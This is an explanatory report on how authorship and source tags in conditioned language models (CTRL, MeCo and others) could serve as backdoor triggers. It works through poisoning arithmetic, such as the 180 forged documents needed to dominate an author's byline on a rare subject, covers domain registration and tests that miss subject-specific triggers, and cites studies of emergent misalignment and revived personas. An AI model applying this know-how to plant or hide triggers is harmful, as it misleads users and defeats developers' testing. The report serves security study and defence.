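# Authorship and provenance tags as backdoor triggers in conditioned language models

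## How authorship and source tags condition a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, most of them from the web. In ordinary training, the documents include no systematic record of who wrote them or where they appeared. Some developers add metadata to each document, such as the author's name, the web domain or a quality label. Each piece of metadata is called a conditioning tag, and a model trained on tagged documents is a conditioned language model. A user of the finished model can supply the same tag to request text of that kind.

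Conditioning a language model on authorship and source tags can make training cheaper and the output easier to steer. But if one tag in the training data consistently marks malicious text, anyone who supplies that tag may get malicious text from a model that behaves well in every test without it. No published experiment appears to have planted such a tag in the pretraining of a conditioned model, so most of the evidence comes from related research on conditioning and on backdoors.

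### From p(x) to p(x | c)

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training repeats one exercise over billions or trillions of them: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every possible next token. For a document x with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the chain rule of probability turns these separate predictions into a probability for the whole document:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

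The training loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these factors. A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total, which moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data.

Now put a tag c in front of the document. Every factor gains one more condition:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

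The architecture stays as it was. The tag is simply extra context, and the model can draw on it at every later position. To see what this does to the output, write the untagged distribution as a weighted average over all the sources in the data:

p(x) = Σ p(c) · p(x | c)

Suppose one document in a hundred comes from a recipe site, half of the site's pages open with a list of ingredients, and no other documents do. A model without tags should open a document with such a list about 0.5% of the time. Given the site's tag, a well-trained conditioned model should do so about half the time. The untagged rate is an average over all sources, and the tag selects one of them. That source can be so rare that a tester who samples without tags would hardly ever see its text.

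Developers also have to decide whether to include the tag's own tokens in the loss. If they do, the model learns to write tags as well as follow them; otherwise, training fits only p(x | c).

### Three forms of tag

Suppose Maria Lindqvist publishes an article on sourdough on a site called breadjournal.example. A developer could put any of these tags in front of the article when training a model on it.

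| Form of tag | What stands before the article | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved token | A single vocabulary entry that stands for "high quality" | The developer's data pipeline, for instance after a classifier has scored the text |
| Byline | "By Maria Lindqvist" | The page's author |
| URL | "URL: breadjournal.example", then a blank line | The web crawler, which records the address it fetched |

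An attacker needs to get a chosen tag and malicious text into the same training document, and how hard this is depends on the type of tag. A reserved token is one the developer adds to the vocabulary for private use, and ordinary text should never produce it. A byline is ordinary text, so any page can carry any name. An author cannot change the crawler's record of a URL by editing the article, but whoever registers a domain chooses both its name and the content published there.

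### From CTRL to MeCo

The idea goes back to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a model of 1.63 billion parameters trained at Salesforce Research on 140 GB of text. Each training sequence was 256 or 512 tokens long and began with a tag, called a control code, for its domain, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Horror. Because every sequence began with a code, the code was in context throughout each document, not only at its opening. The same prompt then produced different text under different codes. After the words "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider under Horror, and about a satisfied customer with a four-star rating under Reviews. Codes could also be combined. For example, Reviews followed by a rating of 1.0 produced complaints about a flimsy phone case.

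A fixed list of codes covers a limited range of topics. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used CTRL as a baseline for a rival steering method, reports around 50 codes and finds a match for only five of its seven test topics, with none for military or space.

URLs are more flexible. Keskar and colleagues put the full address at the start of each web page in one part of their corpus, then prompted the trained model with invented addresses. A CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced a story about George W. Bush when its date was 2007, Barack Obama when it was 2014 and Donald Trump when it was 2018. An address ending in "star-spotted" produced text about astronomy under CNN's domain and celebrity gossip under an entertainment site's domain. These are printed samples, not a measured success rate, but they show that a tag made of ordinary characters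 can steer output in combinations that the training data may not have contained.

The model can also infer a tag from text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tag c given text x, p(c | x), is proportional to p(x | c) · p(c), so the model can rank the likely source domains of a given sentence. Removing the full stop from one sentence about global warming was enough to change the ranking.

Other groups later conditioned models on timestamps, document language and quality scores. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) then tested source tags as a general aid to pretraining, in models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Its method is called Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo).

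For the first 90% of training, a tag giving the domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", precedes every document. The loss covers only the document's tokens, because including the tag's tokens slightly hurt performance in preliminary runs. The last 10%, called the cooldown, uses documents without tags so that the model also works when a user supplies none. The learning-rate schedule and optimiser state carry over to the cooldown, and only the data format changes.

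The cooldown improves performance on prompts without tags. In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues trained models of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and averaged their scores over ten benchmarks, with no tag in the test prompts. Standard training scored 55.7, and training only on tagged documents scored 50.3. MeCo, which includes the cooldown, scored 56.7. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match that score, hence the claim that MeCo saves 33% of the data. Spreading the untagged tenth of the data through the whole run scored 56.4, and extending the cooldown to 30% of training scored 56.2. Each figure comes from a single run. Three repeats of the final tenth of standard training varied by only 0.1 points in average score, but they don't measure the variation between models trained from scratch.

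A drop of more than five points without tags suggests that a model trained only on tagged text relies on the tag for information it would otherwise infer from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) supports this interpretation with experiments on artificial languages generated from formal grammars. Conditioning on metadata made models worse at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short context, which lowered performance on some tasks.

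Not every tag speeds up training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model conditioned on URLs performed as well after 60 billion tokens as a standard model did after 100 billion, while quality scores and labels for topic and format brought no noticeable gain. Gao and colleagues found that topics worked almost as well as domain names, but their topics were phrases of two or three words that another model had written for each document. These results are compatible if, as *Beyond URLs* (2025) suggests, fine-grained metadata speeds up training but coarse metadata does not. Probes of the models' internal representations predicted a document's topic better after training with either kind of tag than after standard training. A tag that doesn't speed up training may therefore still shape what the model has learned, so efficiency figures are a poor guide to how much control a tag has.

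At least one large released model has since been trained with source tags. The StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active per token. Each training example began with a human-readable string that gave its content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion of more than 17 trillion tokens, the loss covered both the string and the text. After that, the string stayed in the context but was excluded from the loss, on the hypothesis that the model had already learned to use it. StepFun gives data efficiency as the reason for the tags, and its account of them mentions neither an untagged cooldown nor a test of whether users can steer the model with the string.

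### What a domain name does to a MeCo model

Gao and colleagues ran all their steering experiments on the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model after its cooldown, so any effect the tags had in those experiments persisted through 16 billion tokens of untagged training.

In one experiment, researchers put a real domain name before benchmark questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. The domain was either that of 4chan, a message board site known for offensive content, or that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, OpenBookQA tests elementary science facts, and the two ARC sets contain school science questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

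| Tag before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

The main result is a gap of 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA, most of which comes from the trivia site. With about 1,000 sampled questions, a single score near 55% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.1-point drop under 4chan could be due to chance. But scores under 4chan fell on all four tests, so a small real effect is likely.

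Invented domains also raised scores, but by less. Gao and colleagues wrote one plausible address for each of their ten benchmarks, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and socialskillsassessment.com for a social reasoning test, without trying alternatives. With worked examples in the prompt, these addresses raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2 for the MeCo model and from 55.7 to 55.8 for the standard one. In their introduction, they attribute a 6-point gain on commonsense questions to factquizmaster.com, but their results table shows a gain of that size for a real site, Fact Monster, so half a point is the safer figure for an invented domain.

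The toxicity test used 4,096 short texts generated by each model without a prompt and another 4,096 generated with en.wikipedia.org in front. Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments, scored them all. With Wikipedia's domain in front, the model trained with tags reportedly produced several-fold less toxicity than the standard model did without a tag. The domain also lowered the standard model's scores, though by less. This is expected because any language model conditions on the preceding text, and systematic tagging strengthens this existing tendency.

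The experiments by Gao and colleagues show that a domain name can shift a model's output after a cooldown, but they are limited evidence about malicious tags. The shifts are a matter of degree, and the toxicity test measured only whether a domain name could reduce toxicity, with no scores reported under 4chan's domain. None of the experiments used training data arranged so that one domain carried a single kind of harmful text.

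### Why safety researchers want tags

Documents can be tagged for safety as well as efficiency. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, and argue that, for safety, it should predict text written by humans. As machine-written text spreads, they argue, a request for exceptionally good research becomes more likely to return a prediction of what an AI system would write, and that system might be hostile. A user who can specify a URL and a date has a better chance of getting a prediction of text from a trusted source. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting both at random points in each training document, preceded by a special token, which would also let a user check what source the model infers for a text.

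They foresaw that metadata could be fake or mislabelled, and they advise developers to commit to genuine metadata throughout training. They worried that a model exposed to false labels might stop treating labels as reliable. This rule only partly protects against an attacker. It excludes forged bylines, but not malicious text that an attacker publishes under their own domain, because the crawler records that domain correctly.

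Other proposals tag undesirable text instead of the trusted source. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) marks segments of training text as good or bad with two control tokens. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special token throughout unsafe passages so that the decoding procedure can steer away from that token. Unlike filtering, tagging lets the model learn from the bad text, and Korbak and colleagues argue that removing such text reduces capability. The drawback is that the finished model contains an explicit label for the text its developer wants to avoid.

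### The vocabulary of backdoors

Keskar and colleagues wrote of control codes that "trigger" a task such as translation. In security research, a trigger is the input feature that activates a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and can switch on at will. The behaviour is absent without the trigger, which may be a strange string, a common phrase or, in this report, a conditioning tag. The payload is the behaviour or text that the trigger switches on. A poisoned document is one that the attacker has placed in the training data to teach the model to link the trigger to the payload.

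Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the fraction of test prompts with the trigger on which the payload appears. The false activation rate is the fraction of prompts without the trigger on which it appears. If the payload appears on 180 of 200 prompts with the trigger and on 5 of 1,000 without it, the rates are 90% and 0.5%. They estimate p(payload | trigger) and p(payload | no trigger), and a backdoor needs a wide gap between them. A model that produced the payload on 90% of all prompts, with or without the trigger, would have the same high attack success rate, but it would have a general fault that any tester would find within minutes rather than a backdoor.

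## When a conditioning tag counts as a backdoor trigger

Every useful conditioning tag makes some behavior much more common when the tag is present than when it is absent, as a backdoor trigger does. In the earlier recipe site example, the rates were about 50% with the tag and 0.5% without it. Those figures would be a moderately good attack success rate and false activation rate for a backdoor, but here the developer wanted this result. The two rates measure how strongly a tag controls the model's behavior, so they can't be used to distinguish an attack from ordinary conditioning.

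### Three tests

Security researchers distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary conditioning tag by the attacker's choices. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes a backdoored model as having a main task, which maps normal inputs to normal outputs, and a backdoor task, which maps inputs containing the trigger to outputs an adversary has chosen. The conflict between these tasks is harder to see in a conditioned language model, whose main task is to produce different text under different tags, than in an image classifier, where the trigger makes the model give a wrong label.

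One way to adapt the definition is to add three tests to the gap between the rates. A conditioning tag is then a backdoor trigger for a payload if:

1. someone other than the model's owner chose to pair the tag with the payload;
2. the owner does not know about the pairing; and
3. the output departs from what a reasonable user would expect from the tag.

The owner is whoever answers for the model's behaviour, usually the developer who trained it.

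The expectation test needs a different baseline from the false activation rate. Suppose a third of the posts on a forum contain insults, compared with 1% of web text overall. A model that writes insults a third of the time under the forum's tag does so more than thirty times as often as web text overall, but the user would expect this from the tag. The same rate under a children's encyclopaedia's tag would be a serious departure from what the user expects. A random string gives the user no reason to expect any change, so the baseline should be the model's output without a tag.

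The questions of choice and knowledge concern what people did and knew, so examining the model cannot settle them. Two companies running identical weights can get different answers. A developer who suspects a tag can measure the gap between the rates, but needs records of where the training documents came from to learn who chose the pairing.

### Four cases

| Case | Did an outsider choose the pairing? | Is the owner unaware? | Does the output depart from expectation? | Who enters the tag | Who bears the harm |
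|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tag for an offensive forum | No | No | No | A user who wants such text | Anyone the user sends it to |
| Rare tag that only the attacker will enter | Yes | Yes | Yes | The attacker | The owner, and other users if the attacker can reach their prompts |
| Forged tag of a trusted author | Yes | Yes | Yes | An ordinary user | That user, and the author |
| Developer's own label for bad data | No | No | No | A user who has found or guessed the label | Anyone the user sends the text to, and the developer |

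The members of an offensive forum write for one another, and the crawler accurately records where they posted. A user who enters the forum's address and gets abuse is getting what they expected. They may use it to harass somebody, but the developer can foresee that misuse and limit it, for instance by blocking the tag. If an outsider posts large amounts of subtly unsafe programming advice on the forum in the hope that a developer will train on it, the same address can produce code with hidden flaws, which users don't expect. The tests therefore apply to a tag together with a payload, and one tag can be an ordinary label for the abuse and a backdoor trigger for the unsafe code.

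The harm from a rare tag, such as a made-up byline that nobody else would type, depends on where the attacker can enter it. In a private chat, only the attacker reads the output, so the attack mainly harms the model's owner, whose safeguards the tag may bypass. The danger is greater when the model reads text from strangers, such as web pages it is asked to summarise. The attacker can then put the tag on a page, and the person who asked for the summary receives the payload.

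An attacker who forges a byline needs no such access. They publish malicious text under a trusted name, and users who want that author's advice enter the name themselves. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a closely related attack on a summarisation model with 140 million parameters. They trained it on 226,711 BBC news articles to write more positive summaries whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. A second model scored sentiment to provide the training signal. They report that summaries became 50% more positive when the name appeared, while the standard measure of overlap with a reference summary fell by only 5%. Summaries of other articles barely changed. Anyone summarising news about that person would activate the backdoor unintentionally and see a readable, plausible result.

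That experiment applies only partly here. The attackers controlled the training process, which someone who only publishes documents can't do, and the name appeared inside the article, not in a tag. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov thought poisoning documents was less practical for obscure names, because the attacker would have to write many good examples by hand. Attackers can now generate such examples easily with language models, so this obstacle has shrunk since 2021.

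A developer's own label for bad data, such as the control token for undesirable text that Korbak and colleagues used, fails all three tests while the developer runs the model. If the developer then releases the weights and another company builds a product on them without knowing about the label, the label meets all three for that company: an outsider chose the pairing, nobody at the company knows about it, and an unfamiliar token unexpectedly produces harmful text. The label has become a backdoor trigger although nobody changed the model or meant any harm. Documenting the label would be enough to reverse this, but documentation would not fix a forged byline, because the user would still trust the name.

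### A trigger that the developer wants

Developers can use the machinery of a backdoor for their own purposes. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, wanted a model to name the dataset that had taught it a given behaviour. They added a debug token to the vocabulary, "designed to function as a backdoor trigger", along with a reserved token for each dataset. Training then used every question and answer in two forms. Without the debug token, the target was the answer alone. With it, the target was the answer followed by the dataset's tag. The total loss combined the two:

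L = L_standard + β · L_debug

where β sets the weight of the second form. The dataset tag is an output here, whereas in CTRL and MeCo the tag is an input. Another part of the training made it an input too. If a developer enters the debug token and one dataset's tag before a question, the model should refuse when the question belongs to that dataset and answer normally when it doesn't.

Mo and colleagues tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models with five datasets, using supervised training for four and reinforcement learning for the fifth. On questions held out of training, the models named the right dataset about 96% of the time on average. They refused close to 100% of the time when the tag matched the question and close to 0% when it did not. In a finer test, the researchers replaced one dataset's single tag with a separate tag for each of 199 fictitious authors, and the models still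 beat the rival tracing methods.

The debug token fails all three tests, since the developers chose the pairing, know about it and get what they expect. The refusals depended on the tag and the topic together, so anyone who tried the tag only with questions from other datasets would have seen nothing unusual. A malicious tag could work the same way, so a few normal answers to general questions would be weak evidence that a tag is safe. But the near-perfect rates are probably a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, because Mo and colleagues set the training objective and showed the model every example both with and without the trigger. Someone who only publishes documents can do neither. Mo and colleagues also warn of "tag spoofing", where someone fine-tunes a model to give false provenance tags that make invented information look credible.

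### Inoculation prompting and accidental triggers

Inoculation prompting also uses text as a switch for non-adversarial purposes, but the developer has less control over it. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, can teach a model unwanted traits along with the wanted ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before every training example and leave it out when the model is in use. In one experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. After training with "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. Anthropic describes a version for models that cheat on software tests, where the training prompts ask for cheating and later prompts do not.

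The method's main use so far is against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues found that including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced these answers for three datasets. The instruction is in the same position as a conditioning tag, and bad text consistently follows it, so whether the trait returns when someone restores the instruction is directly relevant to malicious tags.

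In most published tests, the trained behavior does return when the training instruction is used again. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five datasets of bad advice with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the malicious one. Some of that increase may come from the model obeying an explicit instruction to be malicious.

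In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a milder instruction. They started with a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona when a prompt asks for an unusual answer format, and they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. A model trained without the instruction claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the unusual format. Of ten models trained with it, seven did so at most 1% of the time when the prompt contained no instruction. Adding the instruction back to the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%.

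Other wording could also bring the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of answers in some training runs and in none in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring it back. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers after prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

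These innocent prompts fall between attacks and ordinary conditioning. The developer chose the original instruction and can expect trouble when anyone enters it. But nobody chose the truthful-assistant prompt as a trigger, the developer doesn't know it is one, and it produces the opposite of what a user would expect. Dubiński and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor that the model has learned incidentally, and *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls such prompts "surprising backdoors". A user who types one suffers the same harm as the victim of an attack. The choice test still separates the two cases, because someone who chose a trigger knows what it is and can plan around it.

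Similar wording imperfectly predicts which prompts will revive misalignment. Kwon and colleagues compared two predictors of how strongly a prompt does so: the similarity of its text to the training instruction, and the similarity of the internal states the two produce in the model just before the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation with the misalignment rate was 0.67 for text and 0.89 for internal state. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, the correlation was slightly negative for text and 0.90 for internal state. These results are correlational and come from one family of models, but they suggest that a developer who blocks strings resembling a known bad tag may miss other inputs that have the same effect.

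The trait does not always return. When Dubiński and colleagues used a different instruction against the Hitler persona, only prompts very close to the original revived it. They also trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, harmless variants of the instruction produced no misaligned answers. Restoring the exact instruction produced them about 12% of the time, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection persisted in 6.9-billion-parameter models even with the instruction present.

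It is less clear whether the instruction's wording has to describe the trait. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can stop a model from showing what it has learned once the prompt is removed. This is the closest parallel to a tag with no meaning of its own. In their study of seven set-ups, rephrasing the prompt during training weakened the effect, but a conditioning tag normally keeps the same wording.

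Tan and colleagues obtained a different result with a meaningless marker string. When they put it before every example of insecure code, the model became misaligned even on prompts without it. When the string appeared in 6,000 prompts with insecure code and was missing from 6,000 with secure code, the model was misaligned only when the string was present. The contrast between examples with and without the string probably explains the difference between these two results. If every example carries the same text, the model can reduce its loss by changing its behaviour everywhere. If some examples lack the text, changing its behaviour on those increases its loss. Pretraining on tagged documents provides a great deal of contrast, because almost every document carries some other tag. Compared with inoculation prompting, this should make a payload more specific to its own tag, so that fewer similar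 strings trigger it by accident. No pretraining experiment has tested this.

Fine-tuning alone can also turn ordinary names into cues, though unreliable ones. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 to write in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob", although neither name had any special connection with these habits beforehand. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of the names in front. Bob's name limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but Alice's name was less effective at limiting the spread of capitals.

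Users can also still type a text condition, such as a byline or web address, after the model is released. Riché and colleagues tried replacing the instruction used in inoculation prompting with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that produces the unwanted trait during training and that the developer removes before release. They chose three set-ups in which inoculation prompting was known to create surprising backdoors, then tested prompts that negated the original instruction, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds of prompt revived the trait after inoculation prompting. The simplest adapter created no new backdoors in these tests, although a more elaborate version created several.

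### Is the model only reporting its data?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that a poisoned tag is a backdoor, on the grounds that the fault lies with the documents and the model is accurate. Training rewards a conditioned model for matching the documents under each tag. If every document under a byline recommends a dangerous treatment, a model that recommends the treatment under that byline has learned its data correctly. A search engine would return the same documents for that byline.

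The trouble is that the user and the training process are concerned with different probabilities. Someone who enters "By Maria Lindqvist" wants

p(x | Maria Lindqvist wrote x)

but training fits

p(x | x carries the byline "Maria Lindqvist").

The distribution of text under an author's byline matches the distribution of text she wrote as long as bylines are genuine. Suppose an attacker posts forty malicious articles under her name and the crawl contains none of her own. All the text under her byline is then malicious, even though nothing she wrote is. A model can estimate the byline's distribution perfectly, and its output will still mislead everyone who trusts her name. Including her genuine articles in the crawl would dilute the malicious ones, but the byline would still cover text she didn't write.

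The objection would also rule out undisputed backdoors. An attacker can poison an image classifier by adding training pictures that contain a small sticker and carry the wrong label. A classifier that then gives this label to other pictures with the sticker has fitted its training data too. A backdoor does not have to produce errors either, as the slanted news summaries show.

The sceptic is right about the honest forum, and right that a developer may find no malfunction. A model that has learned the poisoned documents well will have a low loss on them, just as it does on genuine ones. Evidence of forgery has to come from outside the model, for example from the author or a record of who published the page.

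The argument from forgery doesn't cover an attacker who publishes on their own domain, because the recorded address is genuine and the two probabilities are equal. The expectation test still applies if the address suggests a reliable source, such as a hospital or a reference work. Users may also invent plausible addresses, as Gao and colleagues did. Suppose an attacker registers such an address before the crawl and fills the site with malicious text. Users who later invent the same address will then request that text, even though the tag is accurate in every training document.

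## How consistent pairing gives a tag control over the output

If a tag always accompanies malicious text in training, a user who later enters that tag should get malicious text. This depends on four premises, and if any of them is false, a poisoned tag loses some or all of its effect.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Training rewards the model for matching the text under each tag | The model ignores the tag, and the output is the same with it as without it |
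| Most of the relevant documents under the tag are malicious | The model mostly imitates the genuine documents |
| The model can tell the tag apart from other tags | The output blends text from several similar tags |
| The user supplies the tag | The payload appears only when the model infers the source from the rest of the prompt |

### What a model gains by reading a tag

Training can reward a model for reading a tag only if the tag helps it predict the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, work out how large this reward can be. Their model receives a description of each upcoming stretch of text through a separate input, and learns to predict the text from that description and the preceding text. Write C for the preceding text, F for the description and Y for the text to come. Without the description, the average loss cannot fall below H(Y | C), the uncertainty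 about Y that remains given C. With it, the floor is H(Y | C, F). The difference is

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

which is the information F adds about Y beyond what C already contains. A conditioning tag plays the same part as F. If the preceding text already identifies the source, and the tag adds nothing else, the difference is zero and the model has no reason to read the tag.

In the recipe site example, half the site's pages open with a list of ingredients, compared with 0.5% of all documents. If we treat that opening as a single event, the loss from predicting it is 0.69 with the tag and 5.3 without it. Once the list has begun, the source is obvious and the tag adds little. Most of the reduction in loss from using this tag therefore comes at the start of the document, which is also where a user puts the tag and a short prompt.

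When a malicious document reads like ordinary text for several paragraphs, nothing in those paragraphs predicts the turn to malicious content. The tag therefore remains useful until the turn comes, and training favors a model that keeps using it deep into the document.

At least one large model, *Step 3.5 Flash*, was deliberately trained to learn p(x | c), the probability of text x given a metadata string c. During most of its pretraining, the loss covered only the text that followed the metadata string.

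But the reward can be too small to matter, because a few hundred documents in a corpus of 100 million contribute almost nothing to the total loss. A model could ignore their tag and still score well. The argument describes an ideal conditional model, which reproduces the training frequencies exactly. Experiments are needed to show how close a real model comes to this ideal.

### The malicious share depends on the prompt

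For an ideal model, the malicious share sets the rate of malicious output. With m malicious and g genuine documents under a tag, the share is

s = m / (m + g)

In published pretraining experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. If an attacker publishes that many, their effect depends on which other documents carry the same tag.

| Documents counted | Malicious | Genuine | Malicious share |
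|---|---|---|---|
| All documents under an unused tag | 250 | 0 | 100% |
| All documents under an established byline | 250 | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| Documents under that byline on one subject | 250 | 20 | 93% |

An established author with 10,000 documents can still be vulnerable on a subject she has rarely written about. If she has written only 20 documents on that subject and an attacker adds 250 malicious ones under her tag, the model has 270 documents to imitate when answering a question about it, most of them malicious.

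Bayes' rule gives the same result and shows what the prompt contributes. The odds that a document is malicious, given both the tag and the subject, are the odds under the tag multiplied by how much more often malicious documents treat the subject:

(250 / 10,000) × (1 / 0.002) = 12.5

All the malicious documents are about the subject, as are 20 of the 10,000 genuine ones (0.2%). The odds that a document about the subject is malicious are therefore 12.5 to 1, a probability of 93%.

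The tag and the prompt jointly select the documents that the model imitates. If the whole corpus has 50,000 genuine documents on the subject, a prompt about it without the byline draws on 50,250 documents, of which 0.5% are malicious. The malicious share is 2.4% with the byline but no subject, and 93% with both. A tester who tries the byline only on the author's usual subjects would see no malicious text, since the attacker wrote none on those subjects. The refusals that Mo and colleagues built into their model also depended on both a tag and a topic.

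Rearranging the formula gives the number of documents an attacker needs for a chosen share:

m = g · s / (1 − s)

To make up 90% of the documents under a byline, an attacker needs nine malicious documents for every genuine one. If the author has written 10,000 documents, the attacker needs 90,000 to take over the byline as a whole, but only 180 to take it over on a subject she has covered in 20 documents. Her protection therefore depends on how much she has written on the subject the attacker chooses, not on her total output.

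Even for an ideal model, the attack success rate can differ from the malicious share. If only 80% of the malicious documents contain the payload, a share of 93% gives a success rate of 74%. The success rate also depends on how the model picks tokens. Sampling from the model's probabilities reproduces the share, but many systems choose the most probable token at each step. If the malicious documents are nearly identical and the genuine ones vary, the malicious wording can be the most probable even when its share is well below half, so a low share gives less protection than the arithmetic suggests.

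A real model with only 270 documents for a given byline and subject may also draw on what other authors wrote about that subject, which would dilute the malicious text. Confusing one tag with another also lowers the malicious share. If a model treats Maria Lindqvist's byline as interchangeable with those of several other food writers, their documents add to the number of genuine ones.

### Why an unused tag is the easiest case

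Statistical theory also suggests that a trigger works best where genuine data are scarce. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse an attacker who can change the training data but not the training process. In their basic case, a two-class classifier, the attacker takes a fraction ρ of the training examples, shifts each input by a fixed amount (the trigger) and labels it as a target class. They count the attack as successful if, as the amount of data grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks at least as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

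They derive upper limits on both errors. If r is the model's ordinary error on data like its training set, then

error on clean inputs ≤ r / (1 − ρ) + overlap

error on triggered inputs ≤ r / ρ + overlap

The overlap terms, which differ slightly between the two lines, shrink as the trigger moves inputs further from the clean data. A small ρ weakens the attacker's guarantee. At ρ = 1%, the first term for triggered inputs is a hundred times the ordinary error.

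If clean inputs do not vary in some direction, a shift of any size in that direction separates triggered inputs from clean ones, and the backdoor attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for models that generate data. An unused tag resembles such a direction, because no genuine document carries it.

They tested the idea on a generator that produces images of handwritten digits from class labels. They added a new label, "10", and paired it with images of the digit 7 that had a small square in one corner. The trained generator produced the altered sevens under the new label and normal digits under the original ones, with a mean squared difference from the intended images below 0.01 in both cases. The new label resembles the tag in the table's first case, which has no genuine examples and a malicious share of 100%, but it controls images instead of text.

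The theory covers poisoned fractions that stay above some fixed level as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when the fraction shrinks towards zero, as it does with 250 documents in a web-scale corpus. They also find that a larger trigger works better, but *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that in a family of simple models, the trigger's influence on the classifier peaks at a finite strength and then declines. A text tag has no obvious equivalent of trigger strength, so neither result shows that a longer or stranger tag would make a better trigger.

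### A test with an annotation that is always right

Language models can learn to depend on an arbitrary label even when nobody intends them to. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The correct option always carried the annotation "(Reward: 5)", and each wrong option carried "(Reward: 0)". The target answer was always correct, so a model could reach it by solving the question, following the annotation, or both.

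Jia and Wu moved "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option in 300 test questions. The three models fine-tuned with these annotations chose the marked wrong option 97%, 100% and 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models fine-tuned on the same questions without annotations. When the test questions had no annotations, the three models still answered 72% to 78% correctly on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of the problem.

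The word in the annotation did not need to mean anything. Separate models trained with "Score", the neutral word "Temperature" or the invented word "Florp" each followed the annotation to a wrong option at least 99% of the time. This fits with MeCo, where hashed URLs helped training even though no person could read them.

Meaning mattered when the word changed between training and testing. A Qwen3 model trained with "Reward" followed the annotation on 97% of questions when the test used that word, and on 96% when it used "points". The rate was 81% for "Florp", 55% for "Temperature" and 23% for "Cost". The same kind of model also followed formats it had not seen in fine-tuning, such as a quality label of "High" (80%) and a star rating (91%). An attacker may therefore be able to make a nonsense tag work, while training with a meaningful tag may also give related words some control over the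 output. The ranking of the words varied between models and prompt formats, so these figures don't show which words related to a particular tag would work.

#### Reliability is not the malicious share

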